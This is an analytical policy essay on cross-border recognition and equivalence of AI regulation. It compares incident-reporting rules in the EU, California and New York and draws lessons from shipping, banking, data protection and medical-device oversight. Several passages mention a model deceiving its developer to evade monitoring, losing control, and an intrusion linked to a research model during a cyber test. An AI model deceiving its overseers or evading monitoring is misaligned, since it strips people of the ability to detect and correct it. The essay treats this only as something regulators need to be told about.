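Hadfield and Clark propose a variant in which governments would set the results they want, such as a limit on accidents or fair treatment of different groups, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules, monitor its clients and penalize violations. Several states could license the same regulator, so a company could satisfy all of them through one organization, and the states wouldn't have to recognize each other's laboratories.

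In their example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups fairly. Regulators 1 to 3 check whether the training data represent the population, 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the system's results, and 7 uses jury-like panels of people. Canada licenses all seven. Japan licenses 1 to 6 because it doesn't trust the panels, and the United Arab Emirates licenses 4 to 7 because it doesn't trust checks on training data alone.

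A company that hires regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan. A company that hires regulator 7 can sell in Canada and the Emirates, and it could add regulator 6 if the Japanese market were worth the expense. Hiring regulator 4, 5 or 6 lets a company sell in all three countries. It may still have to meet a different fairness target in each country, but it can do so through one regulator and one kind of test.

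Licensing a regulator directly gives each country more control than ordinary recognition does. Japan can revoke the regulator's license itself, without asking Canada's government to discipline a Canadian laboratory. The three countries don't have to agree on a treaty or a definition of fairness. A poorer country could also license a regulator that richer countries already supervise, and benefit from their supervision while keeping the right to revoke the license it granted.

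A common standard could still emerge through the market. Companies that want to sell everywhere have a reason to choose regulators 4 to 6, so regulators that use other methods may lose customers. Hadfield and Clark expect a company that uses regulator 7 to lobby Japan to accept the panels. Japan could still legally refuse, but refusing might be expensive.

The proposal depends on governments supervising the private regulators closely. Hadfield and Clark cite two examples of inadequate oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX properly. A private regulator also has a commercial reason to please the companies that choose it, and states that license the same regulator would have to guard against this. Clark works at Anthropic,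 which would be a customer of private regulators in a regulatory market for frontier AI.

Frontier AI may also have too few developers for the model to work. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government overseeing perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. With a handful of frontier developers, each regulator might depend on one or two clients, and a government would save little by supervising the regulators instead of the developers.

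States could still license laboratories without creating a competitive market. A and B could jointly select two or three nonprofit laboratories, pay them from a common levy on developers, and assign one to each model so that developers could not choose their own tester. Both states would receive the same report, and each would keep its own limit. This arrangement would give the laboratories much less reason to please developers, but it would also remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to attract investment in better tests.

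## Deciding whether another state's rules are equivalent

Even if states A and B share a laboratory, a developer may still have to follow both states' rules. Before B can exempt the developer from B's rules, it has to decide that complying with A's law protects B's public just as well.

B can compare the two laws line by line. Its officials look for a counterpart in A's law to each requirement in B's, and refuse recognition if one is missing or weaker. They need only the texts of the laws, and developers can largely predict the decision. B can instead compare outcomes, by identifying the purpose of each requirement and checking whether A achieves it by other means. This can spare developers more duplicate work, but B needs evidence of how A's law operates in practice. Comparing outcomes also gives officials more freedom to favor a friendly government or keep out a rival's companies.

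### Who has to prove equivalence in trade

Article 2.7 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent. A member has to accept foreign regulations only if it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil the objectives of its own. It must therefore take another member's request seriously, but it decides for itself whether the regulations are adequate.

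The duty is stronger for food safety and for animal and plant health. Under Article 4 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, an importing state must accept foreign measures that differ from its own if the exporting state "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importing state's chosen level of protection. The exporting state must give the importing state reasonable access for inspections and tests. If the exporting state asks for talks on a recognition agreement, the importing state must hold them, but it doesn't have to reach an agreement.

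Few states have met this burden. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, counted 36 decisions to recognize equivalence since 1995, little more than one a year among all WTO members. States had notified only eleven of these to the responsible committee, so the count may be incomplete. Delev and Greaves Siew blame the low number on the structure of the duty more than on its technical difficulty. An importing state may refuse until the exporting state has proved its case, and the two can disagree about what counts as proof.

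They can also disagree about the level the exporter has to reach. Suppose B wants developers to report 95 percent of serious AI incidents on time, but its own law achieves only 70 percent, while A's achieves 75. On one reading of WTO case law, B could reject A's law for falling short of 95 percent. Delev and Greaves Siew find it more persuasive that A needs only to match what B's measures achieve. Their reading is fairer to A, but B would have to measure how well its own law performs, which few AI regulators could do at present.

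An importing state may also hesitate to recognize another state's rules because one decision can lead to more requests. If B accepts A's measures, a third state with equally good evidence can demand the same treatment, and B needs a legitimate reason to refuse. This requirement protects small exporters from favoritism, but it gives B a reason not to recognize any state's measures.

Evidence may not settle whether two states' rules are equivalent if their regulators disagree about how to treat uncertainty. As a precaution, the EU restricted beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, while American risk assessments found the meat safe. The EU and the United States settled their dispute in 2009 with an import quota, without agreeing on the risk. AI regulators could easily reach a similar impasse over a model that has passed every available test if one of them doubts that the tests would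 reveal a dangerous capability.

The food agreement doesn't apply to AI, and the agreement on technical barriers may not either. For models offered as online services, the closest provision is Article VII of the WTO's services treaty, which lets a state recognize foreign licenses or certification by agreement or on its own. A state that recognizes one country must give others an adequate opportunity to show that they qualify too. *The Magnificent Seven* (Foster, 2024), a study of how states reduce duplicate financial regulation, says that a recognition agreement can cover a single sector, whereas a free trade agreement in services must have substantial sectoral coverage. States could therefore make a recognition agreement for AI alone.

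### EU equivalence decisions

Financial regulators have more experience judging whole regimes than food inspectors do. In the EU, the European Commission decides whether another country's rules are equivalent, usually after technical advice from a European supervisory authority. Foster reports that EU law provides for such decisions in about ten sectors and that the Commission had made them for 39 countries. A decision in one sector has no effect in the others, so a country's stock exchanges may qualify while its insurers do not.

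The Commission describes its equivalence test as outcome-based and considers supervision as part of it. For clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller of a derivative and cover the loss if one of them defaults, EU law sets three main conditions. The foreign rules must be legally binding and equivalent to the EU's, the foreign authority must effectively supervise clearing houses and enforce the rules, and the foreign country must have a way to recognize clearing houses from abroad. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) then decides whether to recognize each clearing house, and it needs a cooperation arrangement with the home supervisor to do so.

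In practice, the outcome test starts with a line-by-line comparison. ESMA compared the American and European rules for clearing houses in 2013 and found gaps. The Commission did not adopt its equivalence decision on clearing houses supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) until March 2016. Much of the argument was about margin, the deposit that a clearing house collects against possible losses. For exchange-traded derivatives, the EU required enough margin to cover two days of price movements, but let clearing houses offset one client's position against another's. The US required enough to cover only one day, but clearing houses had to collect margin on each client's position separately.

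Suppose one client has bought 100 contracts, another has sold 60, and a bad day costs 1 per contract. The American rule requires margin on both positions, or 160. The European rule requires margin on the difference of 40, multiplied by about 1.4 because prices usually move further in two days than in one, or about 57. If both clients have bought instead, nothing cancels out, and the European rule requires about 226 while the American rule still requires 160. Comparing only "two days" with "one day" would therefore have been misleading.

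The Commission accepted the American method for clients' positions. The American rule had no such offsetting strictness for trading firms' own positions, so clearing houses that wanted access to the EU had to apply the two-day period to those. An AI authority could likewise accept most of a foreign rule and attach a condition where it falls short.

These decisions are unilateral and revocable. A country that meets the technical criteria still has no right to a positive decision, whereas a food exporter can obtain one by proving its case.

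### Substituted compliance for American derivatives rules

The American approach is narrower because regulators decide which duties a firm may meet by following foreign law. Foster traces the idea to a proposal by Tafara and Peterson for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the proposal, foreign stock exchanges and brokers would apply for an exemption from SEC registration if their home rules and supervision were comparable. The SEC would keep its power to pursue fraud and would need an agreement with the home regulator to share extensive information.

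The CFTC and SEC later applied substituted compliance to derivatives dealers under the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2013 the CFTC approved parts of the rules of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. For each category of its own requirements, such as risk management and record-keeping, it assessed whether the foreign rules achieved a comparable result, even if they were not identical. The CFTC also considered the foreign regulator's supervision program and its power to enforce the rules.

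The SEC issued its first order for dealers in security-based swaps in 2020, for Germany, and issued orders for France, the UK, Spain and Switzerland in 2021. It also assesses outcomes and foreign supervision and enforcement, but each of its orders lists in great detail the provisions of foreign law that a dealer must obey to benefit from the order. A dealer that breaches a listed provision can lose its exemption from the corresponding American duty and so be in violation of it.

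This method would suit AI, where states need to divide a regime by duty, because state B could accept state A's good rules without also accepting its weak ones. The main drawback would be upkeep, because an order that cites a particular article of A's law may become outdated when A amends that article.

Foster describes a British procedure in which the Treasury decides whether a foreign country's rules for clearing houses are equivalent, and the Bank of England decides whether to recognize each clearing house. The home authority is the main supervisor of less important clearing houses. For one that matters to the whole financial system, the Bank relies on home supervision only if it specifically agrees to do so. A host state regulating AI might likewise defer to foreign supervisors only for smaller developers. This would save it little work on frontier models, since nearly every company that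 builds them would belong in the more important group.

### The UK–Switzerland agreement

The UK and Switzerland recognize each other's financial rules by treaty instead of by unilateral decision. In the Berne Financial Services Agreement, signed in December 2023 and in force since January 2026, they agreed, sector by sector, that their laws and supervision achieve equivalent outcomes, and set out when each would defer to the other's regime. Each country keeps its own rules, but neither can end the arrangement as quietly as it could change a unilateral decision.

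The agreement covers banking, investment services, insurance, asset management and financial market infrastructure, but it opens some of these more than others. A Swiss investment firm can serve sophisticated British clients, including individuals with more than £2 million in net assets, without a British license if it first notifies the British regulator. British insurers can sell certain kinds of insurance to large Swiss companies. Ordinary households remain largely outside these new arrangements because they are less able to judge a foreign firm or absorb a loss.

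Such treaties are rare. Foster searched the WTO's databases and found many notifications of recognition agreements for services but few for finance. The two countries also had long experience of supervising large international banks, so each had a record the other could examine. AI supervisors mostly lack such a record. The limit on clients would also work less well for AI. B can keep a foreign investment fund away from small investors, but a model sold only to large companies can still harm people who never use it.

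### The equivalence clauses in American state laws

The closest AI example is within the United States. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* compares clauses in California, New York and Illinois that let a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal rule instead. All three work in broadly the same way:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.
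2. A developer declares to the agency that it will follow the federal rule.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duty as long as it follows the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it violates state law.

The third step lets the state punish the developer even if the federal government doesn't. The clause could even make non-binding federal guidance enforceable, because a developer that chose to follow designated guidance would break state law by departing from it. The developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to the state's rule.

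In California and New York, the clauses cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services "may" designate a federal rule even if it does not require any report to California. The state could therefore waive its own reporting requirement and not be told about incidents. New York closed this gap by requiring developers that follow a federal standard to send the state copies of the incident reports they make under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

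By Morrison Foerster's account, a federal rule in Illinois can also replace the duty to publish a safety framework and the independent audit, which gives developers more relief than in California. But the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that preceded the final law, makes it harder for a federal rule to qualify. The rule must have equivalent incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in equivalent ways and require equivalent outside audits, whereas a federal law on incident reports alone could qualify in California. Under the Illinois text, the agency "shall" designate one or more federal rules, which it can't do if none qualifies.

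The three states could disagree about the same federal rule. If Congress copied their common definition of an incident and set a ten-day deadline, California could approve the rule as stricter than its own 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois, which allow only 72 hours, would probably have to reject it. The phrase "equivalent or stricter" also does not specify how to judge a federal rule with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

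None of the clauses expressly requires a state to assess federal supervision. California's test is whether a rule sets equivalent reporting requirements and is intended to deal with catastrophic risk, not whether a federal agency has the staff to read the reports or the will to act on them. The financial regulators' tests are more demanding about supervision, and a country that adapted the American clause for foreign regimes would need to add a condition on it.

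No state appears to have designated a federal rule as of October 2026. Morrison Foerster discusses designations only as something that might follow future federal legislation, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary early access for cyber tests, is a poor candidate. New York's law is not yet in force. The clauses are useful drafting examples, but nobody knows how strictly officials would apply them.

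The clauses in the state laws also refer only to federal rules. California could not designate the EU's code of practice, South Korea's law, or even New York's law, although New York copied its definition of an incident from California. The states wrote the clauses partly in anticipation of federal preemption. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make courts less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly displaced the state laws. Extending the clauses to foreign rules would require new legislation and might raise constitutional questions about a state's role in foreign affairs.

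### One duty in three legal texts

Serious-incident reporting is a good test case for equivalence because the EU, California and New York all have rules on it. The American entries in the table come from California's Senate Bill No. 53 and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that aligned New York's act with California's. The New York penalties come from BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. The EU's deadlines are in its code of practice, while the binding duty and the fines are in the AI Act.

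| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's involvement in a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Same as California |
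| Start of the deadline | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, or suspects it with reasonable likelihood | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
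| Recipient | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois largely follows New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the enacted law has the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

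New York chose its shorter deadline deliberately. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators insisted on 72 hours and on reports based on reasonable belief. A developer in California might spend a week confirming what happened before the 15 days begin, while one in New York has to report once the facts support a reasonable belief.

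The events that trigger a report differ even more than the deadlines. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, a developer following the EU's code must report the theft within five days. The same theft would not normally count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, because both states require that it cause death or injury. If a model's medical advice killed one user, the developer would have to report the death under the EU's code, but usually not under the American laws unless it resulted from a loss of control or a catastrophic risk.

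The American laws cover some incidents that the EU's code probably doesn't. Suppose a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring during ordinary internal work, and its behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California and New York require a report even if no harm has resulted. The EU's code focuses on incidents that have led to harm or a security breach, so it might not require a report until later.

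The penalties are also hard to compare. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. The EU fine applies to a breach of the AI Act's duty to report "without undue delay". Missing a deadline in the EU's code doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because the code is voluntary. In California, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

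### How the two tests can disagree

If New York could consider foreign rules, the EU's code would fail a line-by-line test of equivalence. The code allows ten days to report a death, while New York allows 72 hours. It also sets no 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger and has no direct counterpart to New York's rule on deceptive models.

For an outcome test, New York's officials might invent 20 incidents they would want to know about: eight thefts of model weights without injuries, six deaths after a developer lost control of a model, four serious disruptions of infrastructure with limited damage and no injuries, and two cases of a model deceiving its developer. If none poses an imminent danger to life when the developer discovers it, and every developer waits until the last permitted day to report, the authorities would receive the following numbers of reports.

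| Time since discovery | EU code | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 days | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 days | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 15 days | 18 | 8 | 8 |

Which reporting rule is better depends on what officials want the reports for. To stop an attack in progress, they may need to know within hours, but to spot a pattern across companies, they can wait two weeks and would rather have reports on more incidents. New York's rule is better if officials need a report within three days to do anything useful, while the EU's is better if they have five. In the five-day case, an outcome test could approve a code that failed the line-by-line test.

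A simple count can also hide the most important difference. The EU's code misses both cases of deception, which New York might regard as the best early warning of a model that its developer can't control. New York could reasonably refuse to accept eight reports of theft in place of two reports of deception, so an outcome test still requires a judgment about which harms matter most.

The disagreement can go the other way. If the EU judged New York's rule by its deadline for reporting a death, it would find New York's 72 hours better than its own ten days. Even a comparison of every deadline would show New York slower only on infrastructure, by one day. But the EU would never hear about the eight thefts. A careful line-by-line comparison would catch this problem because it would cover the definition of an incident as well as the deadlines.

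California's rule has the same definition as New York's but fails on the deadline. An outcome test might still approve it if developers there usually reported within two or three days, but nobody can yet check whether they do. California law requires annual public reports on incidents from January 2027, but these will contain anonymized, combined data and need not include how long developers took to report. New York's reports begin in 2028. An authority that wants to judge outcomes may need confidential data from the other state.

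The Hugging Face intrusion shows why the authority also has to look beyond the reporting rule. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, 2026, six days after the main attack ended. If each rule had applied and its deadline had started that day, reports would have been due in New York by July 22, in the EU by July 24 and in California by August 3, all too late to stop the attack. A state that required developers to monitor their agents continuously might have learned of the attack sooner, even with a 15-day reporting deadline. A line-by-line comparison of reporting duties would miss the monitoring duty because it is elsewhere in that state's law.

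It is also doubtful that the American definition covers the intrusion. No one is known to have been hurt, so the provision most likely to apply is the one on deceptive models. That provision excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's cyber test was such an evaluation. A host state that accepted the American rule as equivalent would want this settled before the next incident.

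The host state would also need a right to see the reports. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York lets its office share them at its discretion with "other governmental entities", a term that may or may not include foreign ones. Financial regulators usually insist on a cooperation agreement before they defer to a foreign supervisor. Without such an agreement, the EU could find New York's rule equivalent and still not be told about an incident.

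If B were the EU, it could accept New York's rule in part. A developer that reported a death from loss of control to New York within 72 hours could send the same report to the European AI Office and meet both duties. It would still have to report stolen weights under the EU's own rule. The developer would avoid a second form and deadline for some incidents, and the EU would still receive the reports that New York doesn't require.

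## Stopping developers from choosing the weakest regime

Once a state accepts the rules of several others as equivalent to its own, a developer can look for the one that will supervise it most lightly. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warned in March 2026 that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one state may move their work to another. The article gives no data, but some exists from other fields. Rules for shipping, banking, data protection and medical devices have all let companies sell abroad under a supervisor at home or one they chose. In some cases the rules were too weak, and in others the supervisor failed to enforce them or had an incentive not to.

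### Ships and their flags

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and that state must make sure the ship is safe. States with *open registries* accept ships from foreign owners and earn fees from them. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, Greek, Chinese and Japanese owners had the largest fleets at the start of 2026, but the largest registries were in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. To Vima reports that Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 of them flew the Greek flag. The ten largest open registries hold 55 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

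These ship registries have a motive to be lenient, because a wreck usually pollutes some other state's coast. Most flag states have joined the safety conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), so their written rules are similar, but enforcement varies widely. Some flag states have few inspectors and leave most inspections to classification societies, private bodies that the shipowner chooses and pays.

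European states responded in 1982 with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Canada later joined. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, or ban it from the region's ports. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans for that year. The Paris MoU also uses detentions over three years to place each flag on a White, Grey or Black List.

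| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detentions per 100 inspections | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2 | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9 | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the White List. The ten flags on the Black List account for about 5 percent of inspections but 20 percent of detentions. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the detention rates of inspected ships do not represent whole fleets, but this selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

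Port inspections have made leniency less profitable for registries. Low-risk ships face fewer inspections, and a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag state is on the White List and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. Delays in port are expensive, so a registry with a bad record can lose customers. Most shipowners have left their home countries' registries, but most of their tonnage has not gone to the worst registries.

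The inspections also seem to prevent accidents. In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) used insurance values and more than half a million ship arrivals to estimate the savings. The average saving per inspection was between $70,000 and $190,000 across five types of ship, but the median was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of inspections produces much of the benefit. The evidence from the inspection schemes is weaker. In *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Asia-Pacific scheme claims that a falling casualty rate proves its success because the rate correlates strongly with detentions, but better ships and navigation equipment could also have reduced casualties.

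Inspectors still miss many dangerous ships. TradeWinds reports that more than 70 percent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected in port that year. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many safe ships also went uninspected. Knapp, who worked on the study, told TradeWinds that inspectors rely too much on a ship's flag and past detentions. Better predictions could nearly halve the number of risky ships inspectors miss.

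Some shipowners respond to inspections by changing flags. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 ships over six years and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change their flag and classification society, as were ships that had done so before. Lloyd's List reports that of the 323 ships that governments sanctioned in 2024, 220 have since changed flag, two thirds of them within three months. Those owners were avoiding sanctions rather than safety inspectors, but their speed shows how easy it is to move a registration.

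Other ships use forged registrations or stay out of port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, which lets them avoid its inspections. Its detention rate rose from 3.0 percent in 2019 to 4.2 percent in 2025, and no single type of fault explains the increase.

In shipping, the common rules were mostly adequate, but some supervisors and their incentives were not. Port inspections corrected much of this for ships that needed to use the port. A host state could similarly test the AI models that foreign developers want to sell there. But those tests would not cover a model that a developer runs only in its own laboratory, like the research model in the Hugging Face intrusion.

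### Icelandic banks under home supervision

European banking law lets a bank licensed in one state open branches in the others, mainly under its home state's supervision. Iceland is not in the EU but takes part in this system through the European Economic Area. Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three largest banks, used it to offer online savings accounts called Icesave in the UK from 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, more than 400,000 British and Dutch savers had over €6 billion in these accounts.

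Iceland's three largest banks had by then grown to roughly ten times the country's annual output, far more than its deposit insurance fund or central bank could support. The British and Dutch governments compensated most of the savers and spent years trying to recover the money. In 2013 the EFTA Court ruled that Iceland had not broken European law when its insurance fund failed to pay during a collapse of the whole banking system. The failed bank's remaining assets eventually covered the deposits, but the host governments bore the risk until then.

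This happened even though Iceland had adopted the same European rules as its neighbors. Its small supervisor could not control banks of that size and had little incentive to slow their growth while they brought jobs and tax revenue to Iceland and took deposits from savers abroad.

Kaupthing, another of the three banks, took British savings through a subsidiary, a separate British company under British supervision and deposit insurance. When Kaupthing failed in the same week, the British authorities moved its online savings accounts to another bank on the day it collapsed. For Landsbanki's branch, they resorted to an anti-terrorism law to freeze its British assets. The subsidiary gave the host state much more control when Kaupthing failed, though it did not make the bank sounder.

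### The lead authority in EU data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets common rules that national authorities enforce. The authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads the supervision of its operations across the EU. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads most of the largest cases.

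Critics accused the Irish data protection authority of being slow and lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, a figure the authority disputed. Ireland proposed fining Meta's messaging service WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, and Ireland raised the fine to €225 million after a binding decision by the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit. In 2023 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers to the United States, but the board insisted on one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

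Ireland has nevertheless imposed most of the largest fines under the GDPR, and it had to investigate several of the world's richest companies at once. It is therefore hard to tell whether its regulator was reluctant to enforce the law or overloaded. There is also no good evidence that the companies chose Ireland for its data protection authority, since tax and language had attracted many of them long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. The supervisor was the weak point, and companies already based in Ireland could benefit from that without moving.

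The GDPR also lets other states impose emergency measures for up to three months. In July 2023 Norway, which takes part through the European Economic Area, temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements on the legal grounds it was then using, backed by fines of one million kroner a day. Norway's action led the board to order Ireland, the lead authority, to extend the ban to the whole area that October, a step Ireland had not taken on its own.

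### The certifier in the breast-implant scandal

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in France. European law let a manufacturer choose any authorized certifier in the EU, and that certifier's approval let it sell throughout the EU. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, in Germany, which approved its quality controls from 1997.

PIP declared a medical gel in its paperwork but filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. The auditors announced their visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries had received PIP implants.

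The law was part of the problem. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the rules then in force did not generally require a certifier to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. A certifier had to do more only if it saw signs of a defect. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the implants it sold. The certifier also had a weak incentive to be strict, because PIP selected and paid it.

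The United States, a host state, had already inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and reported serious faults in its production of another type of implant, but PIP went on selling in Europe for ten more years. A recognition agreement for AI should require participants to share unfavorable inspection reports about a developer, even when they concern a different model.

### When strict markets raise standards

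Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" after the state's car-emission limits, which more than a dozen other American states later adopted. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet its limits, and often finds it cheaper to build the same car for other markets.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) cites evidence that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. That figure does not measure how much privacy improved. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The sites, including those that the GDPR did not legally bind, substantially reduced their connections to outside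 technology providers.

Companies don't always apply one market's strict rules to all their users. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would no longer have a contract with its Irish company, and the law would not cover them. This was easy because Facebook could change the legal terms without rebuilding the service. AI rules that require only a document would be just as easy to confine to one market.

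This upward pull on standards depends on the strict state applying its own rule to imports instead of recognizing foreign approvals. Port inspections improved the large ship registries because ports did not treat a flag state's approval as sufficient.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A shared minimum standard stops developers from choosing the most lenient national rules, and even one well below the ideal can recover most of the value lost to lax rules. But the failures in Iceland and at PIP both happened under common European rules, so the standard also needs to cover supervisors, with minimum requirements for their staff, technical skill, money and powers. These requirements would exclude some poorer states unless others paid for training or did part of the supervision for them.

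The agreement also has to determine which state is home, because a developer can otherwise change supervisors by changing its address.

| Test of home state | Strength | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Easy to prove from public records | Register a parent company in C and leave the staff in A |
| Place of training | The state can inspect the computers | Rent a data center in C, or divide the training among several states |
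| Control | Follows the people who decide on training, safeguards and release | Claim that a nominal office in C makes the decisions |

In an example with invented numbers, strict supervision in A costs a developer $40 million a year more than supervision in C, and registering a company in C costs $1 million. If registration determines the home state, the developer recovers the cost of moving in about nine days. If the home state is wherever the decision-makers work, and moving them costs $2 billion, recovering the cost takes 50 years.

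Control is probably the best main test, as long as officials look at who really makes the decisions. France did this when it fined Google €50 million under the GDPR in January 2019. It found that Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to make decisions about the data processing in question, so Ireland had no right to lead the case. A control test leads to more disputes than a public register, and a company with leaders in two states may need a joint supervisor. The state where training takes place should also have a right to inspect the data center, since the home state can't easily carry out inspections abroad.

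B could limit its reliance on A's supervisor by accepting A's supervision only for developers up to a certain size, or for models below a certain capability, and requiring its own approval above that cap. A similar cap on Landsbanki's foreign deposits would have reduced the damage. Companies above the cap would lose the savings from recognition, and in frontier AI these may be nearly all the companies that matter. B could instead require a large developer to set up a subsidiary in B, as Kaupthing had in the UK. This would give B local records, local assets and a company to sue, but no control over a model in A's data centers.

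Host-state inspection lets B check whether the models A approves meet the standard A claims to apply. As in shipping, B could also use the results to decide how often to inspect, so that companies from a well-run regime face fewer inspections. This is harder with few models. The Paris MoU ranks a flag state only after 30 inspections in three years, and no AI regime is likely to supply that many frontier models to one host state. B would have to judge A on a few detailed inspections, which cost more and are easier to dispute. An emergency power would let B act before such a dispute is settled, but B could also abuse it to protect its own companies. A short time limit, such as the GDPR's three months, would limit this abuse while still letting B act in an emergency.

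Peer audit checks the supervisor directly. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU required unannounced visits to manufacturers and sent joint teams from the Commission and several member states to assess the certifiers. Stricter requirements left too few certifiers for manufacturers' devices, and in 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028. Auditing AI supervisors could cause similar delays. Supervisors may also be lenient with peers who will later audit them, so it helps if a majority can overrule a weak supervisor, as the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland's regulator.

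Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, whichever state supervises it, if victims can sue under the law of the place where the harm occurred. PIP's victims could not be sure of compensation. The company went bankrupt, its insurance covered only women treated in France, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that EU law did not forbid this limit. German courts rejected a patient's claim against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. An AI agreement could require insurance valid in every participating state and provide that one state's approval is no defense in another's courts.

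Developers would pay premiums for liability insurance, and insurers might refuse to cover the worst harms. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth. Liability can therefore supplement supervision but can't replace it.

### A proposal to certify states

Trager and colleagues combine several of these safeguards in their proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states, not companies or individual models. A state would qualify if it had written international minimum standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. The assessors would probably also look at results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it checks how well countries fight money laundering.

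Because the IAIO would have no power to punish anyone, enforcement would fall to certified states. They would bar imports of goods with AI from uncertified states anywhere in their supply chains, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states. A developer that moved to C, which has no certificate, would lose access to the markets in A and B for its model and for any goods made with the model's help, and might be unable to get new chips.

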